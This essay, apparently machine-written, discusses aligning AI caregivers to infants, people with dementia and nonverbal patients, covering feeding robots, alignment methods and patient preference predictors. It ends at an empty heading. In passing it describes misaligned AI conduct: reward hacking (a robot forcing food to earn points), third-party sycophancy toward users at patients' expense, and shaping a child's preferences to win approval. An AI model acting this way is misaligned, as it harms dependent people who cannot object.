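# Aligning AI caregivers to people who cannot give feedback or consent

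## Why the usual methods of alignment fail for people who cannot answer

AI systems and robots have begun to help care for people who depend on others for food, washing, company and medical decisions. Infants, people with advanced dementia, and patients who cannot speak or signal because of illness or injury cannot tell a machine how well it is caring for them. This is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the goals and interests of the people they serve. In its main methods, AI systems learn those goals from people's own ratings, behaviour or corrections. Someone who can give none of these also cannot consent to the machine or dismiss it.

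Such machines are already in use, mostly in trials. UC Davis (2026) has launched what it describes as the first long-term, nurse-led US study of humanoid robots in dementia care. The University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026) is testing an AI-enabled assistive robot in the homes of people with dementia, partly to relieve the relatives who care for them.

### A feeding robot and a turned head

Meals make a good test case because they happen several times a day and a person's response to a spoon is easy to see but hard to interpret. Barrué, Suárez and colleagues (2024), in *NYAM*, describe a feeding robot that they tried in a geriatric hospital in Barcelona. In its most active version, a camera follows the patient's face. When the patient looks at the robot, the arm scoops up food, and when the patient's mouth opens, the spoon moves in. If the patient does not respond within a set time, the software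 classes this as distraction, and a voice urges the patient to keep eating. The next prompt also moves the arm from side to side. As a last resort, the robot says it will come closer, then does. Nurses, relatives or the patient can set the waiting time.

This rule was sensible for the patients in the trial, because hospital carers do much the same and televisions and visitors did interrupt the meals. Of 261 spoonfuls offered to the three patients who had this version, 57 needed a prompt, and 39 of those went to one patient. The patients could also speak up. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026), who studied the same trial as an ethnography, record that some patients who got tired called a stop to the meal before finishing their yogurt. They also list the people the hospital excluded from the trial, including anyone with dementia, delirium or a low level of consciousness.

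Suppose a nursing home now places the robot in front of a resident with advanced dementia, and she turns her head away. The software can interpret this only as wandering attention. Human carers know several other possible reasons, as interviews in *Navigating resistive behavior that adversely affects the intake of food and fluids* (van Buuren, van der Steen and colleagues, 2026) show. One Dutch nursing-home resident turned her head from food and left the table. She began to eat again after staff gave her medicine to protect her stomach, but started refusing again the following year. A man who turned his head away lost about a kilogram a week and died after four months. His son recalled him saying, six months or a year before, that he no longer saw the point. Another woman, who had refused help at meals for more than two years, wanted to be in control but no longer understood how to eat.

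The stomach complaint needed a doctor, the man who refused perhaps should not have been pressed, and the lost skill needed the right kind of help. Moving the spoon closer is a poor response to at least two of the three. Professionals often have to guess why someone won't eat. In *The associations of palliative care experts regarding food refusal*, 62.3% of respondents reported frequently seeing patients refuse to eat, and the possible reasons range from depression to the ordinary loss of appetite that comes with dying.

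### Capacity, ward and guardian

The resident cannot clear the matter up by explaining herself. She lacks *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Legal tests of capacity vary, but it depends more on the decision than on the diagnosis, so someone may be able to choose lunch but not surgery. Capacity can be hard to judge. One woman in the Dutch study, who had advanced dementia and lived at home, told her interviewer that she would refuse a feeding tube, and that if her husband made her have one, she would put him on one for ever. She could certainly communicate a choice, but she did not accept that she had dementia, so it is less clear that she could weigh one.

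Here, a *ward* is a person in care who can give neither usable feedback nor valid consent, whether or not a court has appointed someone to act for them. A *guardian* is the parent, family surrogate or court appointee who has authority to decide for the ward. Guardians traditionally follow two standards. Under *substituted judgment*, they decide as the ward would have decided if able. Under *best interests*, they decide by what is best for the ward overall, which depends on an account of *welfare*, meaning how well the ward's life goes for the ward. People disagree about what welfare consists of, and that disagreement causes much of the dispute over AI caregivers.

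People who lack the capacity for full consent may still show signs of acceptance or refusal, called *assent* and *dissent*. In advanced dementia, a person may dissent by stiffening their body or gripping the nearest object. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* cites researchers who define such acts as meaningful communication that the care itself provokes.

### What each method needs from the person it serves

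In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) gives a short history of alignment in terms of what people have to supply. In his account, they first had to design a reward, later to give a demonstration, and later still only to give a rating.

Reward design is part of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and settles on those that earn the most points. A person has to write the rule that awards the points, and such rules have loopholes. Christian describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was forcing water into him to earn more. A feeding robot that earned a point for every spoonful swallowed would have a similar incentive to force food on the person it feeds. Reward design needs no feedback from the ward, so it can still be used when the ward can't answer,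 but someone else then has to know what a good meal is for this person and express it in numbers.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* spares people the writing of rules. The system watches what someone does and infers what they want, rather as a toddler who sees an adult approach a door with full hands will go and open it. The key assumption, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, is that the person's behaviour is the best way to get what they want, or close to it. Many versions allow for error with a formula of this kind:

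P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here β measures how reliably a person's behaviour reflects their goal. With a large β the person nearly always picks the best action, and at β = 0 every action is equally likely whatever the goal. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the action.

If a ward's β is close to zero, a turned head is about as likely under one goal as under another, and the system ends up with the beliefs its designers gave it at the start. If the designers wrongly assume that β is high, the result is worse, because the system draws confident conclusions from noise. It would conclude that the woman who needed stomach medicine had decided not to eat. Even flawless behaviour is consistent with more than one set of preferences. Christian adds that a child with poor motor skills, or an old person who can hardly move, may be unable to demonstrate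 anything.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system towards outputs that people rate more highly, so people don't have to demonstrate the behaviour themselves. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which most people cannot perform and could hardly steer with a joystick. They repeatedly showed a person two clips and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do one from a few hundred answers, which took about an hour to give. The answers train a reward model, a program that gives each output a score r, commonly on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Developers then applied the method to chatbots, with crowd-workers as the raters. Each answer can be a single click, but it has to come from someone who can tell the better outcome from the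 worse, and in the care of a ward, only the ward feels the outcome.

*Proxy feedback*, meaning ratings, instructions or corrections from someone else, usually replaces the person's own feedback. Dementia research already relies on it. *Anchor-Based and Distributional Responsiveness of the Spanish Version* (Saucedo-Figueredo, Morilla-Herrera and colleagues, 2024) followed 359 people with dementia to study a scale of feeding difficulties. Nurses, nursing assistants and relatives answered every question, even for patients who could still speak. Studies that collect the person's own ratings tend to exclude people who cannot give feedback or consent. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) reports that users with severe arm impairments gave this commercial feeding robot a mean usability score of 82.8 out of 100. The manufacturer ran the trial, which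 excluded people who could not give consent and people whose cognitive impairment would have prevented meaningful participation.

The *assistance game* looks more promising because it assumes the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that doing the task well, as if alone, is generally not the best way for the human to teach the robot. Explaining the task, demonstrating it in order to teach it, and letting the robot ask questions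 can all work better.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example of how much this matters. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which. The shape the human wants needs the next block at the side; the other shape can take it at the side or on top. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes the human chose this move as if working alone, its belief b in the right shape can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b starts below one third, it stays below one half, and nothing the human can do will stop the robot from finishing the wrong shape. The remedy is for the human to consider what the robot will infer when choosing moves, and for the robot to interpret the moves as chosen that way.

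A ward cannot provide that remedy, because it requires someone who knows the goal, can guess how the machine will interpret a gesture, and chooses the gesture accordingly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue, however, that a robot that treats a person's actions as deliberate cues is more responsive to that person even when they are not deliberate. A robot that treated the resident's turned head as a message would at least stop, but it might also mistake a symptom of illness for a decision.

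If the guardian takes the human's place in the mathematics, the method works again, but θ now describes what the guardian wants. The same substitution happens easily with AI advisers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as acting on behalf of a user and in line with the user's expectations, although it also says an assistant should respond to the claims of others. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) observes that alignment often assumes the user is the main beneficiary too. That assumption is false whenever a parent asks about a child or a daughter asks about her father. The paper studies *third-party sycophancy*, in which an AI adviser gives way to its user's preference at the expense of another person who bears the consequences. Clinical guidance tells surrogates to go by the patient's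 known wishes or best interests, but a surrogate's thumbs-up measures neither.

### What is missing in each group

An infant has no earlier wishes to consult, but a carer can be guided by the wishes she will have later. As an adult, she will be glad that someone kept her away from the electrical socket. But her upbringing helps to shape those later wishes, so a robot nurse could win her approval by raising her to approve of its care. This makes a general argument in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) especially relevant to infants. If satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, it cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win compliance by shaping what people come to want.

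By contrast, a resident with advanced dementia once had wishes, and she may have lost them, changed them, or kept them without being able to say so. Unless she recovers, which nobody expects, she will never be able to look back and judge her care. Developers can offer a *preference predictor*, a statistical or language model that estimates what a patient who lacks capacity would choose, but there may be little evidence about any one person. For example, the son of the Dutch man who stopped eating could report only a remark his father had made to a daughter-in-law some months earlier.

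A nonverbal patient may have a full set of current wishes and lack only a way to communicate them. One man in the Barcelona trial could move just his head and one hand. He pressed a button to get spoonfuls of yogurt, and he had asked for custard, which the robot could not yet scoop. A button or switch gives the usual methods feedback to use again, so staff should look for a way to communicate before they guess what a patient wants. Until they find one, they can use tools such as an *observational pain scale*, a checklist for scoring pain from a patient's face, voice, movement and behaviour. But from the bedside, it can be hard to tell whether a patient has no wishes or just cannot express them.

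| | Earlier wishes | Present wishes | Later wishes | What the system has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | None | Immediate wants | Yes, and care helps to form them | The views of a person who does not exist yet |
| Person with advanced dementia | Yes, if anyone recorded or remembers them | Uncertain, and perhaps at odds with the earlier ones | None expected | Which wishes still stand |
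| Nonverbal patient | Usually | Possibly complete | Yes, if the patient lives | What the patient would say now |

A person can fit more than one row. The woman who needed stomach medicine had moved to the Netherlands, and by the time of the interviews she had lost most of her Dutch. She used Spanish or French, and the staff understood no Spanish. Her husband thought she could no longer explain herself well in Spanish either. Her silence came partly from dementia and partly from a language barrier, and the staff could not easily tell how much came from each.

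### When a carer should refuse

Even perfect knowledge of what a person wants would not settle how to care for them, because good carers do not always do what the person wants. Christian makes the point mainly with children, whom parents sometimes have to refuse or physically hold back. A system that infers what a compulsive gambler wants and provides it would enable the gambling. He suggests four possible grounds for refusing. The carer may have aims that override the child's, as when a parent stops a child from being electrocuted. Chatbots that decline to help build a bomb similarly put the community's aims above the user's. The carer may be acting for the child's future self, or siding with the person's higher goals against lower ones. Finally, the carer may do what is good for the person, whatever the person wants. On this last ground, Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge,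 who has shown that wanting and liking are distinct systems in the brain, so what a person wants does not reliably indicate even what they will enjoy.

Christian does not choose among these, but the choice matters a good deal for a ward. Considering the future self is some help when caring for an infant, but almost none when caring for someone who is dying. Following a person's higher goals is possible only if they have ranked their goals, as the resident may once have done and an infant has not. The carer's own aims need the most checking, because the ward cannot complain. An objective account of welfare would cover everyone, but people have not agreed on one to put into a machine.

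### Five views of what the system should serve

Some people think the robot should do what the resident asked for, or would have asked for, while she still had capacity. Others would put her present experience first, so that her comfort or distress at this meal outweighs what she once said about meals like it. A third group would let the guardian direct the robot, much as a nurse or relative already sets how long the feeding robot waits. A fourth would set limits in advance that no estimate of her wishes could override, such as never pushing a spoon at a closed mouth. A fifth thinks a machine should not be the carer of anyone who cannot refuse it.

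These views differ on facts as well as ethics. A machine can serve a person's present experience only if it can infer her welfare from her behaviour and body. Letting guardians direct the machine depends on how well families and staff judge the life of someone who cannot answer, and on whether their feedback reflects the ward's interests or their own. The case against machine carers is harder to make if robots have helped people with dementia and young children. Anyone who would allow a robot any contact with the resident has to say what can replace the consent she cannot give.

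## The view that the person's earlier wishes should govern

For most of her life, a resident with advanced dementia could say what she wanted, and on one view those wishes should still decide how others treat her. An AI caregiver would follow the choices she made while she had capacity, or the best available estimate of what she would have chosen. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of this view in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Researchers have since begun to build software that could make such estimates.

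### Dworkin and the case of Margo

Dworkin borrowed his main example from a medical student, Andrew Firlik, who used to visit a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She liked to read mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from one visit to the next. She painted the same picture again and again, and she enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

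Dworkin thought that doctors who respected Margo's autonomy would follow the document in which she refused life-prolonging treatment. People have *experiential interests* in things they enjoy while doing them, such as eating well or watching a football match. They also have *critical interests* in whatever makes their lives good by their own considered standards, such as being close to their children. A father whose children only pretend to love him may feel as happy as any other, but one of his critical interests has gone unmet. Critical interests concern a life as a whole, so in Dworkin's view they outlast the ability to think about them. Margo can no longer ask whether her life is going as she meant it to, but if she believed that years of confusion and dependence would spoil it, prolonging those years makes it worse. Even a guardian who considered only her best interests would then have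 a reason to follow the document.

Dworkin also had to explain why a document signed years ago should bind anyone now. He argued that we should respect people's choices because choosing lets them shape their lives by their own character and convictions, even when they choose badly. If the reason were instead that people know best what is good for them, Margo's earlier decision probably would not bind anyone, since she had no idea then what dementia would be like. On Dworkin's view, advanced dementia takes away the ability to shape one's life, so Margo's present wishes cannot cancel a decision she made when she had that ability. He called the lasting authority of such decisions *precedent autonomy*. People can still change their minds while they are competent. A Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood and then, still competent, begs for a transfusion should get one.

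Dworkin conceded that people might have good reasons to treat a contented woman against her earlier wishes, but he thought they should admit they were overriding her autonomy. Rebecca Dresser and Agnieszka Jaworska later challenged him on behalf of the woman as she is now.

The same reasoning would apply to a machine caregiver. If the resident had written that nobody should spoon-feed her once she stopped recognising her family, a feeding robot should not feed her, even on days when she looks at the spoon and opens her mouth. A system that learned from her behaviour would get this wrong, because it would treat her open mouth as evidence that she wants to be fed.

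### Substituted judgment in practice

Most people leave no document like Margo's, and those who do often leave one too vague for the decision at hand. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out how surrogates are supposed to decide. Surrogates first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. Failing that, they use substituted judgment, working out her likely choice from her values, past decisions and remarks. If she never had capacity, or nobody knows anything about her values, they go by her best interests.

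Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity. The claim is that others should do whatever the answer is. But the answer depends on how much the imagined patient is assumed to know. If Margo had capacity and reread her document, she might confirm it, but she might revoke it if she also knew how much she enjoyed her days.

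Surrogates also misjudge patients' wishes fairly often. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies from 1966 to 2005 in which surrogates predicted what patients would want in hypothetical situations. They were right about 68% of the time and frequently projected their own preferences onto the patient. Surrogates may not be much more accurate even when they have discussed the subject with the patient beforehand.

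In their own study, Meier and colleagues asked 667 people in Switzerland, all aged 50 or over, what their partners would want, and compared the answers with what the partners had said. On cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), 27.3% were wrong, and others did not know. On life-prolonging treatment after a probably permanent loss of capacity, 81.3% were right and 8.4% wrong. But 94.6% of the respondents wanted to forgo such treatment, so a stranger who always answered "forgo" would have been right more often than the respondents were, even excluding those who said they did not know. Yet more than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's medical wishes rather well or very well.

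### How preference predictors work

If a stranger with the right statistics can predict a patient's wishes as well as her spouse can, a computer might too. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *Patient Preference Predictor* (P3). As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, sex, religion, education, health and attitudes, and ask what they would want in various medical situations. They would then train a statistical model to predict people's choices from their characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics and the model would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler suggested that the result could be something for the family and doctors to discuss, a default that the surrogate can reject, or a stronger default that gives way only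 to compelling evidence about her values.

Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, show the kind of patterns such a model can detect. They analysed the answers of 1,430 Swiss residents aged 58 and over, from the same survey as the study of couples. With other characteristics held equal, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely than men to want CPR. People aged 75 or over were 20.4 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people without a partner were 8.2 points less likely than those with one. Added together, these differences give a gap of roughly 40 points between a single woman of 80 and a man of 60 who lives with his wife, without any information about what either of them values.

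Many critics found that disturbing. They argued that a woman's treatment should depend on her own values, not on what other women her age tend to say. Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a *Personalised Patient Preference Predictor*, or P4, which they defend against its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The P4 would start from a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records, so that her phrases and opinions become more likely in its output. Doctors or relatives could ask this "digital psychological twin" about a treatment. The team was still working on its prototype when the paper appeared in April 2026.

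Another way to personalise a predictor is to question people while they can still answer. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a system that uses structured scenarios to learn how much a person cares about longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and how those priorities change with the situation. The system applies these priorities to new medical decisions and shows which values led to a recommendation and where the person's answers conflict. P4-DT, a 2026 version, also learns from dilemmas.

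### How often predictors are right

An incapacitated patient cannot say whether a prediction of her wishes is correct. Earp and colleagues add that if doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her. Researchers therefore mostly test predictors on people who still have capacity. They ask what each person would want in an imagined situation and count how often the prediction matches the answer.

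Georg Starke and colleagues ran the largest such test of a medical predictor described here, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Starke and his co-author Ralf Jox had earlier doubted that a P4 could work. Using data on 1,811 people from the Swiss survey, the team trained three models to predict whether each person would want CPR. One used demographic facts, one added the sort of information found in medical records, and one added personal preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models predicted better than the people's partners did.

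The best model's 70.6% accuracy is a real improvement over always guessing "yes", though a modest one for a decision about life and death. In Vilpert and colleagues' sample, which overlaps with this one but is not identical, 58.6% wanted CPR, so always guessing "yes" would be wrong about 41% of the time, compared with about 29% for the best model. In the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, the hosts recall that partners scored about 58% and that a fair number of them answered "I don't know". If those answers counted as errors, part of the models' advantage over partners came from guessing where a spouse declined to. The hosts also recall that demographic facts such as age and sex predicted more than people's stated values did, which counts against the hope that personal information will replace statistics about groups.

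The choice of baseline may also explain a disagreement about how accurate surrogates are. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts their accuracy no higher than chance. The 68% figure contradicts this if chance means a coin toss, but surrogates may well do no better than someone who always gives the most popular answer.

Language models have achieved similar or higher accuracy in smaller or more artificial tests. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments with different features. GPT-4 predicted their choices with 70.5% accuracy. In a test that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

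In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people each trained an AI agent to speak for them and then considered CPR in five scenarios. The agents agreed with their owners 86.7% of the time (65 of 75 decisions). But the scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, so a stranger could probably agree with many of the participants by accepting CPR for the infection and refusing it in the last weeks. P4-DT reached 81.7% in a study of only 12 pairs. That sample is too small to tell whether P4-DT is better than the Swiss model, and the two did different tasks.

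### What accuracy can hide

A predictor can score well and still know very little about the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why by dividing each answer to a survey question into two parts:

person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from the average

A system that gives everyone the average answer captures what people have in common but nothing about how each person differs from the average. It still scores well where most people answer alike, because those differences are small. Ahn and colleagues used four public datasets to compare this crude method with language models given descriptions of specific people. The average answer was more accurate on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. They also subtracted the average from both the models' predictions and the real answers, and measured how well the remainders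 matched. The squared correlation ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%, where 100% would mean that predicted and real deviations rose and fell together perfectly.

In one dataset, 2,058 people had answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable, so the models were missing more than passing moods. Most of this stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, a person may like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do, and a general description of her won't reveal either. Even with a rich profile of the person, the language model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

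These results weaken one argument for the P4. Earp and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with access to people's interviews predicted their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. According to Ahn and colleagues, the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were when they repeated their own answers two weeks later. That ratio does not separate knowledge of the person from knowledge of the average. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could check, fine-tuned models recovered less of the question-specific part than the original models did, falling from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance in one and from 5.67 to 0.52 in the other. The comparison with a P4 isn't exact, because the fine-tuned models learned from many people's survey answers, while a P4 would learn from one patient's records and answer questions about treatment.

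*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar result for moral choices. It tested whether language models could predict how individuals would allocate a donated kidney. Giving the models twenty of a person's previous decisions brought little or no systematic improvement, even though these closely resembled the test questions. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82.4% accuracy when people had to choose one patient, and 76.1% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained information about the individual that the language models failed to use. This is a reason for caution about predictors that learn from example dilemmas in a prompt, although a better method might extract more information from them.

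The stated wishes can mislead too. The Swiss survey asked whether people would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped, without specifying an illness. Vilpert and colleagues point out that most respondents were in good health, and that people largely refuse CPR in studies that specify terminal cancer or advanced dementia. Some who wanted CPR may also have overestimated their chances of surviving it. In the same Swiss population, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, linked a wish for CPR to overestimating survival rates. Even a model that reproduced these answers perfectly could therefore give wishes that rest on a misunderstanding.

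An AI caregiver would mostly face smaller decisions, such as whether to coax a resident to eat lunch or have a male nurse wash her. Few people have left a record of what they would want in such cases.

### Whether a personal model adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personal language model fails whatever the patient's records contain. If they contain her views on the decision, doctors and relatives should read what she wrote, because fine-tuning would blend it with everything else and lose the date, the listener and whether she was joking. If they do not, the model will still answer, using patterns from the general population to fill the gap. The answer may be no more personal than the P3's, but it will sound like her, and a frightened family may mistake the style for evidence of her wishes.

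Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. This software would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, grouped by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would still have to interpret them. In the case of the Dutch man who stopped eating, a retriever might at best have found a message repeating his remark about no longer seeing the point. The family would have seen that it was months old and could have asked what prompted it. With a P4, the message would only have slightly influenced the answer.

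The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because many records fall between the two cases. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes but have written for thirty years about independence, her faith and her mother's last illness. Such clues carry information. When Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to people's earlier survey records, it explained 9.0% of the variance in their deviations in one dataset and 15.4% in another, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language model. But the regression used other people's answers to determine what the clues meant, and Marchegiani would regard that as a return to population statistics. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants the most accurate guess, but if the decision should rest on the patient's own reasons, retrieval is safer, at least until a personal model's answer can be traced to the words of hers that produced it.

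### Prediction and choice

Even a perfect predictor of a person's choices might not give Dworkin what he wanted. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that an advance directive is itself a choice, as well as evidence about what someone would choose. Similarly, a contract is not binding until someone signs it, even if a friend knows for certain that they would. Funer and Hempeler conclude that a prediction should carry less weight than a directive, and that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people plan their care while they can as into building predictors.

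Earp and colleagues accept that a directive should come first and that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They offer the P4 for cases without a directive, where the alternative is usually a relative's guess. That guess is no more an act of the patient's will than a computer's prediction is. Critics such as Starke and Jox reply that a relative who has shared the patient's life can follow her reasoning, and that respect for her requires following it as well as reaching the right answer. This objection is fair when the surrogate is a close and attentive daughter, but weaker when the only surrogate is an official the patient has never met. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' workshops could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

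A patient can also turn a prediction into a choice if she uses the software before losing capacity. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. She could also leave an instruction to consult a predictor later, as many people might. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part in decisions about them, and 15.2% did not. But on Dworkin's own terms, a majority's preference cannot authorise anything for a resident who never said what she wanted, and she may be one of the 15.2%.

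### Wishes that change

Wishes about treatment are fairly stable but not fixed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients kept the same end-of-life preferences over time and through changes in health, while about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor that learned a patient's old preference will give it with as much confidence as a current one.

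When someone changes their mind before losing capacity, the difficulty is finding evidence of the change. Dworkin would want the most recent competent decision to count, so a predictor should take into account when a person wrote something, and fine-tuning on two decades of email tends to obscure that. A change after the loss of capacity raises a moral problem that more data will not solve. A man who dreaded dependence may find, once he is dependent, that he minds it much less. On Dworkin's theory, someone who can no longer judge his life as a whole has not revoked the judgment he made earlier. This is easiest to accept when the earlier decision was informed and the present wish looks like confusion, and hardest in Margo's case, where she was guessing about a life she had never lived and now seems to enjoy. Earp and colleagues themselves recommend asking incapacitated patients about their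 current attitudes, both as clues to their former wishes and because those attitudes may matter in their own right.

### People who never had considered wishes

An infant has made no earlier competent decision to honour or reconstruct. Wilkinson and colleagues consider a tool they call a *Paediatric Personalised Patient Preference Predictor*, or P5, which would instead estimate what a child will later think of a decision that adults have to make now.

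Wilkinson and colleagues' leading case is Hannah, who had leukaemia at four and then heart failure caused by the chemotherapy. At 12 she refused a heart transplant, although her doctors thought she would die within months without one, and she insisted that she would not change her mind. The real girl the case is based on later accepted the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad. If a P5 could have forecast this reliably, Wilkinson and colleagues think the adults would have had some reason to resist her refusal. A forecast that she would stand by it would have been some reason to let her go home. Neither forecast would settle the matter, because some ethicists hold that a young person who understands a decision has a right to get it wrong.

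Developers might build such a tool by adapting what Wilkinson and colleagues call a *digital life model*. It would combine a model of someone's present values with evidence about how similar people's views changed after similar events, including how far their feelings differed from what they had expected. Testing it would be difficult, because the outcome may be years away and nobody can observe the life a child would have led after the other decision. Like upbringing in general, the decision may also help produce the preferences the model predicts, so the child's later approval would be weak evidence that the adults chose well. The adults would also have to decide whether to count the views she will hold at 18 or those she will hold at 40.

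Wilkinson and colleagues therefore deny that a P5 could support substituted judgment. They think it would be most useful for children like Hannah, who have some ability to decide but not full capacity, and they would use its forecasts to help judge the child's best interests. An infant has no settled values to forecast from. People with a severe cognitive disability from birth may never form considered wishes about their care, so their carers have to start with best interests.

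## The view that the person's present experience should govern

Some people would start from best interests for everyone who lacks capacity, even those who once had firm views about their care. An AI caregiver built on this view would go by how the person's life feels to her now and how it will probably feel later. It would not make her worse off for the sake of something she wanted years ago. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, defended the view against Dworkin. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska also thought Dworkin gave the present too little weight, but her reason was that many people with dementia still have values.

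### Dresser's reply to Dworkin

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it, as Margo could. In a 1986 article quoted in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024), she had already argued that a patient's best interests depend on her physical and mental capacities, so carers have to ask what that patient can still experience. Privacy and dignity matter to most competent adults, but Dresser thought it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. She also pointed out that a decision made today can change only the present and the future.

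Her other reasons concern the directives themselves. In a session of the US President's Council on Bioethics, *Bioethical Issues of Aging II* (2004), she said that healthy people often have a poor understanding of what they are deciding, and that people don't update their directives because they don't notice their preferences changing. She described a study in which dialysis patients wrote directives for advanced dementia and then said how strictly their families and doctors should follow them. About a third wanted strict obedience, a third wanted to allow some leeway, and a third wanted the directive to be ignored completely. If that is typical, many of the people whose autonomy Dworkin wanted to protect did not intend their directives to be binding.

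A directive can harm a patient by refusing treatment that would relieve her pain or prolong a life she values, or by demanding every treatment, including those that hurt a great deal and achieve little. Some directives even refuse feeding by mouth. Dresser, in *Advance Care Planning*, gives potential harm to people living with dementia as one reason to limit them. If a resident had signed such a directive but now opened her mouth for the spoon and seemed to enjoy her lunch, a feeding robot that followed Dresser would feed her.

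### Whether an old wish can make a present life better

Dworkin could reply that following the directive is good for the resident, whatever she feels about it. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, tests this with a woman she calls Rupina, who has a directive and pneumonia like Margo's. When Rupina signed, she was well informed and knew that some people with dementia are happy, but she simply disliked the thought of ending her life that way. Now she enjoys most of her days and is afraid of dying.

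Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for Rupina. The argument rests on Hawkins's *nonalienness principle*. Something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds to it then with a pleasant feeling or a favourable judgment, or would do so if she were aware of it. Rupina would understand that she was in danger and would be frightened, so letting her die does not meet this condition.

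The principle still allows carers to do things a person dislikes. Broccoli can be good for a child who hates it because it keeps her healthy enough to play football and turn cartwheels, which she enjoys. If nobody could trace even an indirect link from the broccoli to something she responds to, Hawkins would begin to doubt that it was valuable for her at all.

Dworkin's theory can avoid this problem because he judged a life as a whole and compared its last stage to the last scene of a play. Hawkins asks when Rupina would receive the benefit of a better ending. She does not receive it while she is dying and afraid, and it seems odd to say that something benefits her but at no time in her life. This will not persuade someone who already thinks that lives have value as wholes, but that person has to accept that the benefit may never be apparent to Rupina.

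Hawkins's argument is only about what is good for Rupina. Someone could accept all of it and still withhold the antibiotics out of respect for her autonomy, as long as they admitted that they were making her worse off.

### People with dementia who still have values

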